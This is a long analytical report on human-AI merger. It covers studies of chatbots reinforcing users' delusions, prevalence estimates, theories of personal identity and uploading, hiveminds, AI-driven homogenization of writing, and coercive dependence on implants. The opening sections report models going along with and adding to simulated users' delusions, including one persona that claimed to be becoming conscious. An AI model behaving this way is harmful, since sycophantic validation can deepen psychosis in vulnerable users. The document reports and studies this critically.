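Researchers have also sent chatbots messages written in the voice of someone losing touch with reality and scored the replies. *The Psychogenic Machine* tested eight models in 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which a simulated user became steadily more delusional. The models tended to go along with the delusion, and offered help or a warning in only about a third of the turns that called for it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that the models did worse when the script only hinted at the delusion, which is worrying because people in the early stages are likely to hint.

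Twelve turns are far fewer than the thousands that some users exchange, so Nicholls and colleagues tested the effect of a long history. In a conversation with an earlier OpenAI model, one of them played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. Over 116 turns, the model took the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence. The researchers then sent the same set of test messages to five other models after giving them none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it. Each model received the history as though it had written Anima's part. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety.

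GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave risky replies, which tended to get worse as the conversation history grew. Sometimes they added new material to the delusion, and sometimes they tried to keep Lee safe while accepting his belief that he lived in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave much safer replies, and the longer history made them intervene more strongly. They often drew on the existing relationship, taking responsibility for the earlier messages so that Lee would not feel betrayed.

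This is good evidence that companies can prevent much of the problem, since four of the five models came out within a month of one another and the safe ones were no less advanced. It also means a short test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. But Nicholls and colleagues used only one history, about one delusion, and a researcher playing a part may behave differently from someone who is unwell. Companies have since released newer models, and a good result for one version doesn't guarantee one for the next.

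### How many people are affected

OpenAI published the most widely quoted estimate in October 2025. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, and in 0.01% of messages. Nicholls and colleagues report that a study of Claude found, at comparable rates, severe potential for distorting users' sense of reality. They also put ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million, and 0.07% of that would be about 630,000 people.

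Some of those people would have been ill without ChatGPT. Surveys suggest that about four adults in every thousand have a psychotic disorder at any given time. OpenAI's estimate, which also includes mania, is less than one user in a thousand. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because many people with these conditions will not reveal them to a chatbot in a particular week. Still, the estimate alone is not evidence that psychosis is more common among ChatGPT's users than among everyone else.

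Researchers have also counted cases in hospital records. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at a medical centre in Tennessee, covering December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had made their symptoms worse. In Denmark, Olsen and colleagues found 38 psychiatric patients whose notes suggested that a chatbot had harmed them, though not always by reinforcing a delusion.

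| Who counted | Among whom | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users in one week | Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of users |
| Bergson and colleagues | 215,712 mental health patients in Tennessee | Psychosis that chatbot use made worse, according to clinical notes | 28 patients, or 0.013% |
| Olsen and colleagues | Psychiatric patients in Denmark | Possible harm from chatbots, according to clinical notes | 38 patients |

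Bergson and colleagues overstate the agreement when they say their figure converges with OpenAI's, since one is more than five times the other and they cover different people over different periods. The hospital figure is probably too low, because a clinician has to ask about chatbots and write down the answer, and people like Brooks may never see a psychiatrist. Severe cases that reach a hospital appear to be rare, but nobody knows how many milder ones there are.

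### Cause or trigger

In the Tennessee records, the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and brought on new ones in a previously healthy person in only 3. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than among patients who had used AI harmlessly. That difference could mean that chatbots start the illness, but 25 of the 28 had already taken psychiatric medication.

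Early psychosis could also lead people to chatbots. According to the scoping review, people in a first episode often search the internet about their strange experiences, and they can now ask a chatbot instead. If someone asks whether the neighbours can read minds, a sycophantic chatbot may agree where a search engine would return a page of links, and that agreement could turn a passing suspicion into a conviction.

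Technology has long supplied the content of delusions. A classic psychiatric paper of 1919 describes patients who believed that a distant machine was influencing them, and later patients have worried about radios, satellites and implanted chips. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, argue from this history that the risk has precedents. They are right about the content, but a chatbot, unlike a radio, can answer a user's questions and praise him for uncovering a supposed plot.

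The evidence that chatbots can worsen delusions is stronger than the evidence that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Some reported cases involve people with no psychiatric history, but a few such cases would be expected by chance among hundreds of millions of users. Most of the Tennessee cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which fits the model's reputation for flattery, but far more people were using chatbots by then. Researchers could learn more from national health registers. If chatbots cause many new cases, first episodes of psychosis should rise as use spreads, and fastest in the groups that use chatbots most.

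### Whether one charge supports the other

The developers and users accused of delusion share some vocabulary, but this alone does not show that they share the same delusion. All 19 users in the Stanford study discussed themes such as awakening, consciousness or superintelligence with a chatbot, and Kurzweil writes about a universe that wakes up. Language models learned from a great deal of science fiction and futurism, so some of it very likely comes out in conversations about their own nature. Kulveit suspects that AI personas now help spread softer forms of successionism, such as talk of a cosmic partnership between humans and machines.

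Kurzweil set his date for human-level AI more than twenty years before ChatGPT existed, so he cannot have got it from a chatbot. A user's delusion about Anima has no bearing on whether machines will outthink people by 2029, and if they do, that would not show that Anima was conscious. Developers who use chatbots all day might be more exposed to flattery than other people, or more alert to it, but nobody has published evidence either way.

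The chatbot cases bear on merger because the unquestioning trust that Clark and Chalmers's standard requires would also remove the protection that doubt gives a chatbot's user. Otto's notebook holds only what he wrote in it, but a chatbot can praise a bad idea and add to it. For the friendship with a chatbot that Altman envisions to make people wiser, the chatbot will have to contradict them when they are wrong, and they will have to keep consulting other people.

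## The loss of individuality

Many critics of merger fear that people would lose their individuality, which can mean three things. A person might cease to exist and leave a more capable being in their place. They might survive, but no longer as a mind distinct from others. Or they might keep a separate mind but come to think like everyone else. Each could happen without the others, so each needs its own arguments and evidence.

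### Schneider's warning

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that people who radically enhance their brains "may, unbeknownst to them, end their life in the process". Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an extract from her 2019 book *Artificial You*, describes two ways this could happen. If microchips can't support consciousness, someone who replaced the conscious parts of their brain with chips would become what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves as before but feels nothing. Even if chips can support consciousness, enough changes might produce a different person. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines a person who adds a chip to improve working memory, adds another years later to connect to the internet, and keeps adding more. She asks at what point that person would stop being themselves.

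Change alone can't be fatal. A woman of seventy has different opinions, abilities and friends than she did at seven, and has forgotten most of her life at that age, but nobody thinks the girl died. To say which changes would be fatal, Schneider needs a theory of personal identity, which explains what makes someone the same person over time. She thinks Musk and other advocates of merging with AI should consider the main theories before recommending it.

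### What makes someone the same person

On a bodily theory, a person survives as long as enough of their living body does, or at least enough of their brain. Bernard Williams supported this view in 1970 with a thought experiment. A captor tells a man that tomorrow he will erase the man's memories, give him someone else's, and then torture him. The man would probably still dread the torture, which suggests that he expects to be the one who feels it.

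In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought that a person continues wherever their memories do. Modern psychological theories add beliefs, intentions and character, and they allow for forgetting by counting indirect connections between different times in a life. A woman of seventy may remember nothing from the age of seven, but she is connected to that child if she remembers being forty and at forty remembered being seven.

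Kurzweil holds a version of this theory that treats the mind as a program the brain runs. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water is always new. He argues that he can't be the matter he is made of, because even neurons replace all their molecules within a month. This is wrong about DNA, since carbon dating has shown that the DNA in cortical neurons is about as old as the person. Most of a neuron's other molecules do turn over, but a bodily theory can allow for this, because it requires the body to stay alive, not to keep the same atoms.

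The pattern theory is also awkward for Kurzweil, who hopes to become a million times more intelligent. If he is his pattern, he should worry about an upgrade that size. He can reply that he can survive changes to his pattern if they are gradual, but then his survival depends on an unbroken history, and the pattern itself matters much less.

Some philosophers and many Buddhists hold that there is no self, only a stream of thoughts and sensations. Schneider notes that a person with this view might still want enhancement, because they value superintelligence and would like their successor to have it. They would then be hoping for a successor rather than hoping to merge with AI themselves.

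| Theory | Surgeons replace the brain piece by piece | A scan destroys the brain and starts a copy | A scan starts a copy and leaves the original alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | The person dies once too little tissue is left | The person dies | Only the original is the person |
| Psychological or pattern | The person survives | The person survives | Both qualify, though they are two people |
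| Pattern plus an unbroken path through space and time | The person survives | The person dies | Only the original is the person |
| No self | There was no self to lose | There was no self to lose | There was no self to lose |

### Replacing a brain slowly

Chalmers defended gradual uploading in his 2010 paper on the singularity. He imagines that surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain each month with circuits that do the same job, so that after 100 months no tissue remains. His argument has two premises:

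1. Replacing 1% of a brain with parts that work in the same way leaves the same person.
2. If every replacement leaves the same person, then the man at the end is the man at the beginning.

The second premise is hard to deny, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. The first is more doubtful. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. A defender of the bodily theory could say that the man dies in the same way, but not in any particular month.

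Chalmers also doubts that the man's consciousness would disappear as artificial parts replaced his brain tissue. It would have to vanish at a single step, which seems arbitrary, or fade while he went on insisting that colours looked as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience. But the man's insistence would prove little, because the artificial parts do whatever the tissue did and would make him say the same thing whether or not he still felt anything.

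### A copy beside the original

Schneider's main example comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain condition that could kill him at any moment, so he pays a company to scan his brain and transfer him to an android body. The android will inherit his property and legal identity, and the original Jake will live out his days in a comfortable colony on the moon. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life. When a doctor tells him that the scan has finished, he is still in his old body, and he realises that "this me is still doomed".

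The android and the man on his way to the moon both have Jake's pattern, so on the pattern theory both are Jake. But they are in different places, and one can die while the other lives. Schneider concludes that having the right pattern isn't enough. She suggests also requiring that a person trace an unbroken path through space and time, which the man does and the android doesn't.

Schneider then says this requirement would rule out any kind of uploading as a way to survive. That claim is too broad, because Jake would trace an unbroken path if surgeons replaced his brain inside his own skull over 100 months. Her argument is strong against scanning but much weaker against gradual replacement.

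Many people think that the man in Chalmers's example survives, while Jake has only gained a twin. Yet the two procedures could produce the same machine, with the same memories, and they become hard to tell apart if the surgeons work faster. A replacement that takes 100 months looks like something a person could live through, but one that takes a tenth of a second looks like a scan that destroys the brain and starts a copy. The surgeons could also save every piece of tissue they remove and put the pieces back together, as Thomas Hobbes imagined someone doing with the old planks of a ship. The rebuilt brain would then have the original matter, while the artificial one would have the unbroken history. Anyone who thinks people survive gradual replacement must say either that survival depends on how the machine was made as well as on what it is, or that a scan can preserve people too.

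No experiment could show whether a person had survived the procedure or been replaced by a perfect copy, because the survivor and the copy would both remember going into the clinic and report that the procedure had worked.

Physics might rule out perfect copies of a person. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) asks whether the no-cloning theorem, which says that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, meaningfully limits the copying of brains, and he regards this as an open scientific question. Physicists can transfer such a state only by destroying the original, so if being Jake depended on the exact quantum state of his brain, there could never be two Jakes. But even an imperfect copy would cause Jake's problem, since an android with nearly all his memories would still believe it was Jake.

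### Whether identity is what matters

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that people should care about psychological connection to later people rather than identity. He imagines that surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a different body, and that either half can sustain his memories and character. If only one operation worked, the man would survive. But both work, and two people wake up. They can't both be him, and there is no reason to choose one over the other, so strictly speaking he no longer exists. Yet he is psychologically connected to both of them, and it would be strange to call this as bad as death when the only difference is that a second operation also succeeded.

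Parfit found this liberating. He had once felt imprisoned in himself, and when he changed his mind "the walls of my glass tunnel disappeared". He would have told Jake that dying on the moon was almost as good as ordinary survival, because the android would carry on his memories, plans and affections. That would be some consolation if Jake wanted his work finished, but less if he was afraid of dying, since he would still be the one who died. Parfit has shown that identity can't be the only thing worth caring about, but most people in Jake's position would still want to know whether they would be the man on the moon or the android.

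His view is more useful for Schneider's other case, in which someone adds one enhancement after another. Psychological connection comes in degrees, so there need not be a hidden moment at which the person dies. Suppose someone ordinarily keeps 98% of their memories, values and habits from one year to the next. After 20 years, about 67% would remain. If yearly upgrades reduced the annual figure to 90%, only about 12% would remain after 20 years. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure psychological connection this way, but they show how a person could lose most of what they cared about while each upgrade seemed harmless. This is a better version of Schneider's warning, and it also suggests adding enhancements slowly and keeping the ones that don't change a person's attachments.

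Vinge saw a similar difficulty in living forever. He wrote in 1993 that a mind that never grew would eventually repeat itself like a loop of tape, while one that kept growing might, after thousands of years, feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

### Minds that run together

Vinge also wondered what would happen to the ego once people could copy and merge pieces of it and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. Torres expects uploading to lead to something similar. Uploaded people could share memories, personality traits and experiences as easily as we now share files, so the boundaries between them would become porous and everyone would meld into a "giant amorphous digital hive mind".

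Two uploads that shared a memory would still be two minds, however. If one gave the other its memory of a wedding, both would remember it, much as two guests do now. Copying a whole mind also produces two minds, which start to differ as soon as they have different experiences. Two minds become one only if they think together so closely that neither could reach the same decision alone. Uploads might connect this way, but they could also keep their memories private, and Torres gives no reason why they would all choose to merge. Competition could be one reason, if linked minds outperformed separate ones. The Foundation for American Innovation essay finds that pressure in decades of science fiction, where extreme technology drives characters towards "reducing the number of human entities", but novels are weak evidence about what real people would do.

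An article in The Conversation bases a similar fear on integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's proposal that consciousness depends on how much information a system combines into a whole. The philosopher Philip Goff points out that, under this theory, if the internet ever made society more integrated than a single brain, society would become conscious and individual brains would stop being conscious in their own right. The article takes the theory to suggest that all minds are heading for such a merger. But Goff doesn't claim that society will become that integrated, and messages between people carry far less information than the connections within one brain. The article also concedes that there is little evidence this could happen.

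### Twins who share brain tissue

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, come closer to a natural test than anyone else. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay most of the signals from the senses to the rest of the brain. When doctors covered one twin's eyes and flashed a light at the other, they recorded a response in the visual area of the covered twin's brain.

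The journalist Susan Dominus visited the twins for *The New York Times Magazine* in 2011. She described Krista eating ketchup while Tatiana, who dislikes it and wasn't eating any, tried to scrape the taste off her own tongue. Dominus often heard each girl say "I" but never heard either say "we". Most of what is known about the twins comes from their family, journalists and a few informal tests, so nobody can say exactly how much they share. But they seem to share sensations directly and still have different tastes, moods and wills, so two people's brains can evidently be very closely connected without the two becoming one person.

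Engineers have built no link between brains that is nearly as close. In an experiment that Rajesh Rao's group at the University of Washington published in 2019, three people in separate rooms played a game like Tetris together. Two of them could see whether the falling block needed turning, and each answered yes or no by looking at one of two flashing lights. A computer read the choice from electrodes on their scalps. The third person couldn't see where the block would land, and received each answer through a magnetic pulse to the back of the head, which produced a flash of light for yes and none for no. Five groups of three made the right choice about 81% of the time. This was real communication from brain to brain, but each message carried only a yes or no, which an ordinary light could also have signaled.

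The two halves of one brain communicate through about 200 million nerve fibres. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 200,000 fibres. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that people might one day learn to use an artificial link between brains just as the two halves of a brain learn to use theirs. If so, fully merging two brains would need a far denser connection than today's implants can make, and people would probably have to spend years growing up with it.

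### The case for a hivemind

*In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (Danaher and Petersen, 2020) argues that people should at least be open to such a merger. It distinguishes rational unity, in which a group's members share beliefs, goals and plans, as a good team does, from phenomenological unity, in which they share experiences, as the Hogan twins appear to. Both come in degrees, and at the extreme the members merge into a collective and no longer have separate moral value.

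Their opening argument is that moral views have changed before. A typical white man in Europe in the late 1700s would have accepted slavery and denied women equal rights, so people today should suspect that they are mistaken about something too, perhaps the importance of individuals. This is a fair argument for humility, but the history it relies on supports valuing individuals, because the campaigns against slavery and for women's rights succeeded largely by insisting that each person counts.

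Danaher and Petersen then give four reasons to want a hivemind. People long for intimacy, but having separate minds always leaves a barrier between them. Large problems increasingly need large teams, which would work better if they thought as one. Attachment to oneself makes people selfish, and losing it might make them as impartial as Parfit hoped. Finally, many people find meaning in belonging to something larger, and a collective could outlive its members.

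The argument from intimacy is attractive up to a point. A couple who could feel each other's pain might understand each other far better, but if they became one mind, neither would have anyone to be close to. The reply that the logic of intimacy allows a complete merger overlooks this. The argument from impartiality has a similar problem, because a single mind that looks after all its parts is looking after itself, and it might care no more for outsiders than a selfish person does. The promise of a longer life depends on the question that divided Jake from his android, because a collective could outlive its members without preserving them.

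Christine Korsgaard and Tim Christie, two philosophers who criticise Parfit, doubt that people could give up individuality. Korsgaard points out that each person has one body and has to settle on one plan for it. Danaher and Petersen answer that some people feel no lasting self, including the philosopher Galen Strawson, who describes himself as a series of short-lived selves. But even if Strawson feels that way, he still has to decide what to do with his one body. Their better answer is that Korsgaard's point depends on present technology, as she accepts. If several bodies could act on one plan as easily as two hands do, the practical need for one mind per body would weaken.

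### Rights, blame and votes

The article in The Conversation suggests that a hive mind would end individuality and the institutions that rely on it, including democracy. In an election, for example, if a thousand people had merged completely, giving them one vote would punish them for merging, while giving them a thousand would let a single will outvote 999 separate citizens. Conversely, a rich uploaded mind could make a million copies of itself before polling day. Any voting rule would have to define what counts as one person, which the technology would make unclear.

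David Lyreskog, an ethicist at Oxford, expects links between brains to change how people understand agency and responsibility. If a desire could pass from one person's mind to another's, someone might act on it without either person knowing whose it was. Courts could hold the linked group liable as a whole, as they do with companies, but people who had merged completely could not resign or keep their own rights as a company's employees can.

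Danaher and Petersen say that nobody should force people into a hivemind. They reject a comparison with selling oneself into slavery, because a slave still has a will and suffers from being unable to follow it, while someone who dissolved into a collective would have no separate will to frustrate. Danaher and Petersen instead compare joining to suicide or euthanasia, which some people think a person can rationally choose. They say members of looser unions should be free to leave.

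This is consistent, but it makes joining sound much less inviting. It also makes the freedom to leave less secure than it looks, because members can use it only if they are still able to want to leave. A link that slowly brought everyone's wishes into agreement would remove objections without answering them, and the collective could then truthfully report that nobody wished to go. Danaher and Petersen sensibly advise trying moderate forms before taking any irreversible step. A trial would be informative only if people disconnected for a while and decided during that time whether to return.

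Advocates of a hivemind also reply that communist and nationalist regimes were poor attempts at one, because they had other aims and lacked the technology. That may be true, but much of the suffering under those regimes came from leaders who claimed to speak for a united people and silenced dissenters. Better technology for uniting minds would not obviously make such leaders less dangerous.

### Lanier on the wisdom of crowds

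Jaron Lanier worries about a loss of individuality that requires no implants. In his 2006 essay "Digital Maoism", he complained that Wikipedia kept describing him as a film director despite repeated corrections. He was more troubled by the growing belief that a collective is wiser than its members and deserves more trust than any named author. Lanier accepts that crowds can be good at some tasks, such as setting a price, when somebody else has framed the question, the answer is simple enough to check, and individuals control the quality of the information. But he thinks they are bad at deciding which questions to ask. He has since made a similar complaint about AI, arguing that a language model combines many people's work and obscures who they were.

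Wikipedia has turned out better than Lanier feared, partly because its editors argue, cite sources and reverse one another's changes. But his point about individuals has a mathematical basis. Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity, and each is typically wrong by 10. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average is typically wrong by only 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because everyone consulted the same source, the average is typically wrong by about 7. The average of all 100 estimates is then about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. This weakens the claim that a hivemind would be better at solving problems, because members who shared their thinking would tend to make the same mistakes.

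People can think alike without their minds merging. Two students who copy the same textbook may write nearly identical essays, but neither can feel the other's headache. The Hogan twins, who are conjoined at the head, seem to feel each other's sensations, yet they disagree about whether they like ketchup. Studies of whether AI makes writing more alike therefore don't measure whether minds are merging, even when they use the word "hivemind".

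### Whether language models give the same answers

In the best-known study, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues had more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, 50 times each. They reported 25 of the models in detail. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, using the same kind of measure that Conduit uses for its predictions, on which 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gave exactly the same one. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models said that time is a river, and some said that it is a weaver.

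Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of such pairs also scored above 0.8. They also tested metaphors on 12 subjects and found that those about time were among the least varied, so time was a favourable example for Jiang and colleagues to choose. Changing the instructions alone made the answers more diverse.

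The criticism weakens the finding but doesn't refute it. Answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. In the critics' test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors for time included a river. The most important gap is that neither group gave people the same task, and people might also often compare time to a river.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison using stories. Each story passed through six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising, with a different contributor at each stage. Some chains were all human, some were all AI, and the rest had a person in one role. The study involved 333 people and produced 427 stories. Independent readers rated the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, against 4.35 for the all-human ones. But AI stories written from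 the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.47 for stories written by people. Two AI chains independently produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious machine as compensation for a lost daughter.

Li and colleagues found that when a person wrote the plan and AI did everything else, the stories were more varied than all-AI ones, and readers found them just as creative. Having a person revise the AI's draft also made the stories more varied, but it made them somewhat less creative. The experiment used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, so newer models might do better or worse.

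### Whether people who use them write alike

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most studies compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. Most users do something in between. The most influential experiment on mixed writing, by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in 2024, gave some writers an AI's idea for a short story and left others to think of their own. The AI's ideas made individual stories more creative but also made the stories more similar to one another. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) reanalysed the 293 stories using three ways of representing meaning and found the increase in similarity with all three. A common adjustment to the scores reversed the result, but they traced the reversal to a flaw in the adjustment.

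For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays were as varied as those of people who had no chatbot. Heavy users' essays were more alike, and were about 69% more likely to avoid taking a side. Heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else. Because people chose how much to use the chatbot, the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

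Another test in the same paper avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them using comments from a human expert. The students' own revisions had made small changes in many different directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, the models sometimes altered an essay's conclusion.

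Evidence that whole communities have started to write alike is much weaker. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same. But Liu and Shu show that such measurements can easily mislead. An earlier study by Liu had found that conservatives' comments on Reddit, a discussion site, became more alike after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Similarity scores rise with the length of a text, and those comments had been getting shorter for years before they stopped shrinking. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals remained. On two technical sites of the Stack Exchange network, answers grew longer after ChatGPT's release, which also made them seem more alike than they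 were. After accounting for length, Liu and Shu found no sign that ChatGPT had made writing more uniform in either Reddit group or on the technical sites.

The effect of AI may also be small when people do their own writing. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) compared people who wrote short essays alone with people who received brief comments from either Claude or ChatGPT, using data from 247 participants. The average similarity of their ideas was 0.735 without help and 0.748 with it. That difference is probably real but would be hard to notice, and the help also improved the essays.

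A third group received comments from both chatbots, each with a different role, such as raising counterarguments or checking the evidence. Their ideas were about as varied as those of people who wrote alone, at 0.737, though some found two advisers distracting. Kumar and colleagues changed the number of chatbots and their roles at the same time, so it isn't clear which change helped. The roles may well have mattered more, because Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' models often give much the same answer to the same request.

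## Coercive dependence on AI and implants

Participants in these writing experiments could stop using the chatbot when they had finished, but critics of merger also worry about technologies that people can't stop using or never freely adopted. Coercive dependence is reliance on a technology that a person cannot refuse or give up without unacceptable loss. It combines dependence with coercion or competitive pressure, though any of the three can occur alone.

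### What makes dependence coercive

Coercion in the strict sense requires someone to make a threat. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1969 that a person makes a threat by proposing to leave someone worse off than they could otherwise expect to be, and an offer by proposing to leave them better off. An employer who pays staff a bonus for using AI is making an offer. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, made a threat in 2025 when he gave his engineers a week to start using AI coding tools. He then fired some who had no good reason for not doing so.

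Competitive pressure comes from what rivals do. If every other translator in a city works twice as fast with AI, a translator who refuses it will lose customers, even though nobody has threatened her. A person depends on a technology if losing it would deprive them of something important. Such dependence can be welcome, as when a diabetic depends on insulin.

Dependence becomes coercive in two ways. Some people have to adopt a technology because their employer demands it or because rivals who use it would otherwise take their livelihood. Others adopt it freely but come to rely on it so heavily that they can't give it up without losing too much. The supplier can then raise the price or change the product, and these users have to accept it.

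Whether pressure counts as coercion when nobody makes a threat depends partly on how the word is defined. Aristotle described a captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody has coerced him, though he would never have done it in calm weather. By that standard nobody has coerced the translator either, and a definition broad enough to include her would make almost every market coercive. But people can regulate economic competition, unlike a storm, so a government that could relieve the pressure and chooses not to shares some responsibility for it. "Coercive dependence" is therefore a looser term than Nozick's "coercion", and it covers the translator if she would lose her livelihood by refusing AI.

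### A race that both rivals lose

Suppose Priya and Tom compete for a prize worth 10, and an enhancement that guarantees victory over an unenhanced rival costs 2. If neither enhances, each has an even chance of winning and expects 5. If only Priya enhances, she wins and nets 8, while Tom gets nothing. If both enhance, their chances are even again, and each expects 5 minus the cost, or 3.

| | Tom stays as he is | Tom enhances |
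|---|---|---|
| Priya stays as she is | 5 each | Priya 0, Tom 8 |
| Priya enhances | Priya 8, Tom 0 | 3 each |

Whatever Tom does, Priya gains 3 by enhancing, and the same goes for Tom. Both therefore enhance, and both end up with 3 instead of 5. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Enthusiasts reply that enhancement does more than help people win, since a better memory would be worth having even on a desert island. If enhancement also brings each rival a private benefit, each ends up with 3 plus that benefit. When the benefit is above 2, the total is more than the 5 each started with, and both gain from the race. But a benefit above 2 also exceeds the cost, so the reply works when people would have wanted the enhancement even without a rival.

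People want different things, however, so merger could benefit society as a whole and still harm some of them. Suppose Tom gets a private benefit of 5 from an implant and Priya, who hates the idea of surgery, gets none. If both enhance, Tom ends up with 8 and Priya with 3. Their total rises from 10 to 11, but Priya loses 2, and she would lose 5 if she refused. Tom could give her 2 and still come out ahead, but the contest doesn't require him to.

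The prize might also grow. If two enhanced scientists find more cures than two ordinary ones, and this raises the prize above 14, each gets more than 5 after paying for the enhancement. The enthusiasts' reply therefore works better for research than for competition over a promotion.

The supplier may do better than either competitor. Suppose the contest takes place every year and the 2 is an annual subscription fee. Once both competitors are enhanced, whoever cancels gets nothing, so each will keep paying at any price below 5, and the supplier could collect nearly the whole prize. Other suppliers would normally force the price down, but that requires customers to be able to switch, and changing a brain implant takes another operation.

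Pressure to accept an implant is still mostly hypothetical. Erler and Müller think it is most relevant to soldiers, who must obey orders, and less relevant to civilians for the foreseeable future. Pressure to use AI software already exists, as Coinbase's engineers found. Musk's warning that humans must connect to AI or fall behind it describes a similar race, but one against machines, which an agreement might not be able to stop.

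Handing society over to AI would give people even less choice than implants do, because a person can decline an implant but can't opt out of living in a society that AI directs. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a society.

### Implants that lost their makers

The best evidence of what people lose when they give up an implant comes from people who did not choose to stop using theirs. More than 350 people had received the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave some blind people a crude form of vision. Barbara Campbell had used hers for four years when it beeped and shut down while she was at the top of a staircase in the New York subway. The patches of light and dark that she had learned to use disappeared. Pixel Envy's *Second Sight's Retinal Implants Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* quotes her story from an investigation by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

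The manufacturer, Second Sight, had run into financial trouble. According to Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants*, the company stopped offering upgrades in March 2020, when it announced it was laying off 80 of its 108 employees. It then concentrated on a newer implant for different patients. Argus users could keep a device that nobody would repair or have it surgically removed. Ross Doerr, another user, told Science Friday he had learned that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise".

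These patients' case shows how dependence can cause harm without malice. Nobody had forced them to accept an implant, and Second Sight did not abandon them to extract more money. In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Sandberg compares their case to "bricking", in which a smart device stops working because its maker no longer supports it. Unlike the owner of a bricked speaker, however, Campbell could not buy a replacement.

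Sometimes another company takes over an implant when its maker fails. The French firm Pixium Vision developed PRIMA, the retinal implant that won European clearance in July 2026, but ran out of money. Fortunately for PRIMA's users, Science Corp bought the technology in 2024. *A brain implant is not a product until it lasts* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) reports Science Corp's three-year results. Of the 18 people tested, 14 could read at least 15 more letters on an eye chart than before. The trial had implanted 38 people, and the article rightly raises the question of why so many were missing from the results, while cautioning that a missing result doesn't mean the device failed.

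Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, came to depend on a brain implant after joining a trial by NeuroVista, a Seattle company, in 2010. Sixteen electrodes on her brain sent signals to a unit she carried, which showed a red light about fifteen minutes before a seizure. That gave her time to take medication, and she had no seizures while she had the device. "We became one," she says of the device in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*.

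NeuroVista ran out of funding in 2013, and surgeons removed the implant. MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that Leggett and her husband had offered to remortgage their house to buy it. The philosopher Frederic Gilbert interviewed her over six years. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), which he wrote with Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook, describes her lasting trauma after the removal. The paper suggests that removing the device may have infringed her rights, because she lost abilities that she had gained only with it.

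Another patient in the same trial, Hannah Galvin, hated her implant. It correctly predicted as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, so the warning light flashed constantly, and she became depressed. She complained but felt nobody at the company took her seriously, and she was enormously relieved when surgeons removed it. The device worked very well for only three of the ten patients who completed the trial. Leggett was one of the three, and she had the most to lose because it had helped her so much.

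### Whether old consent still counts

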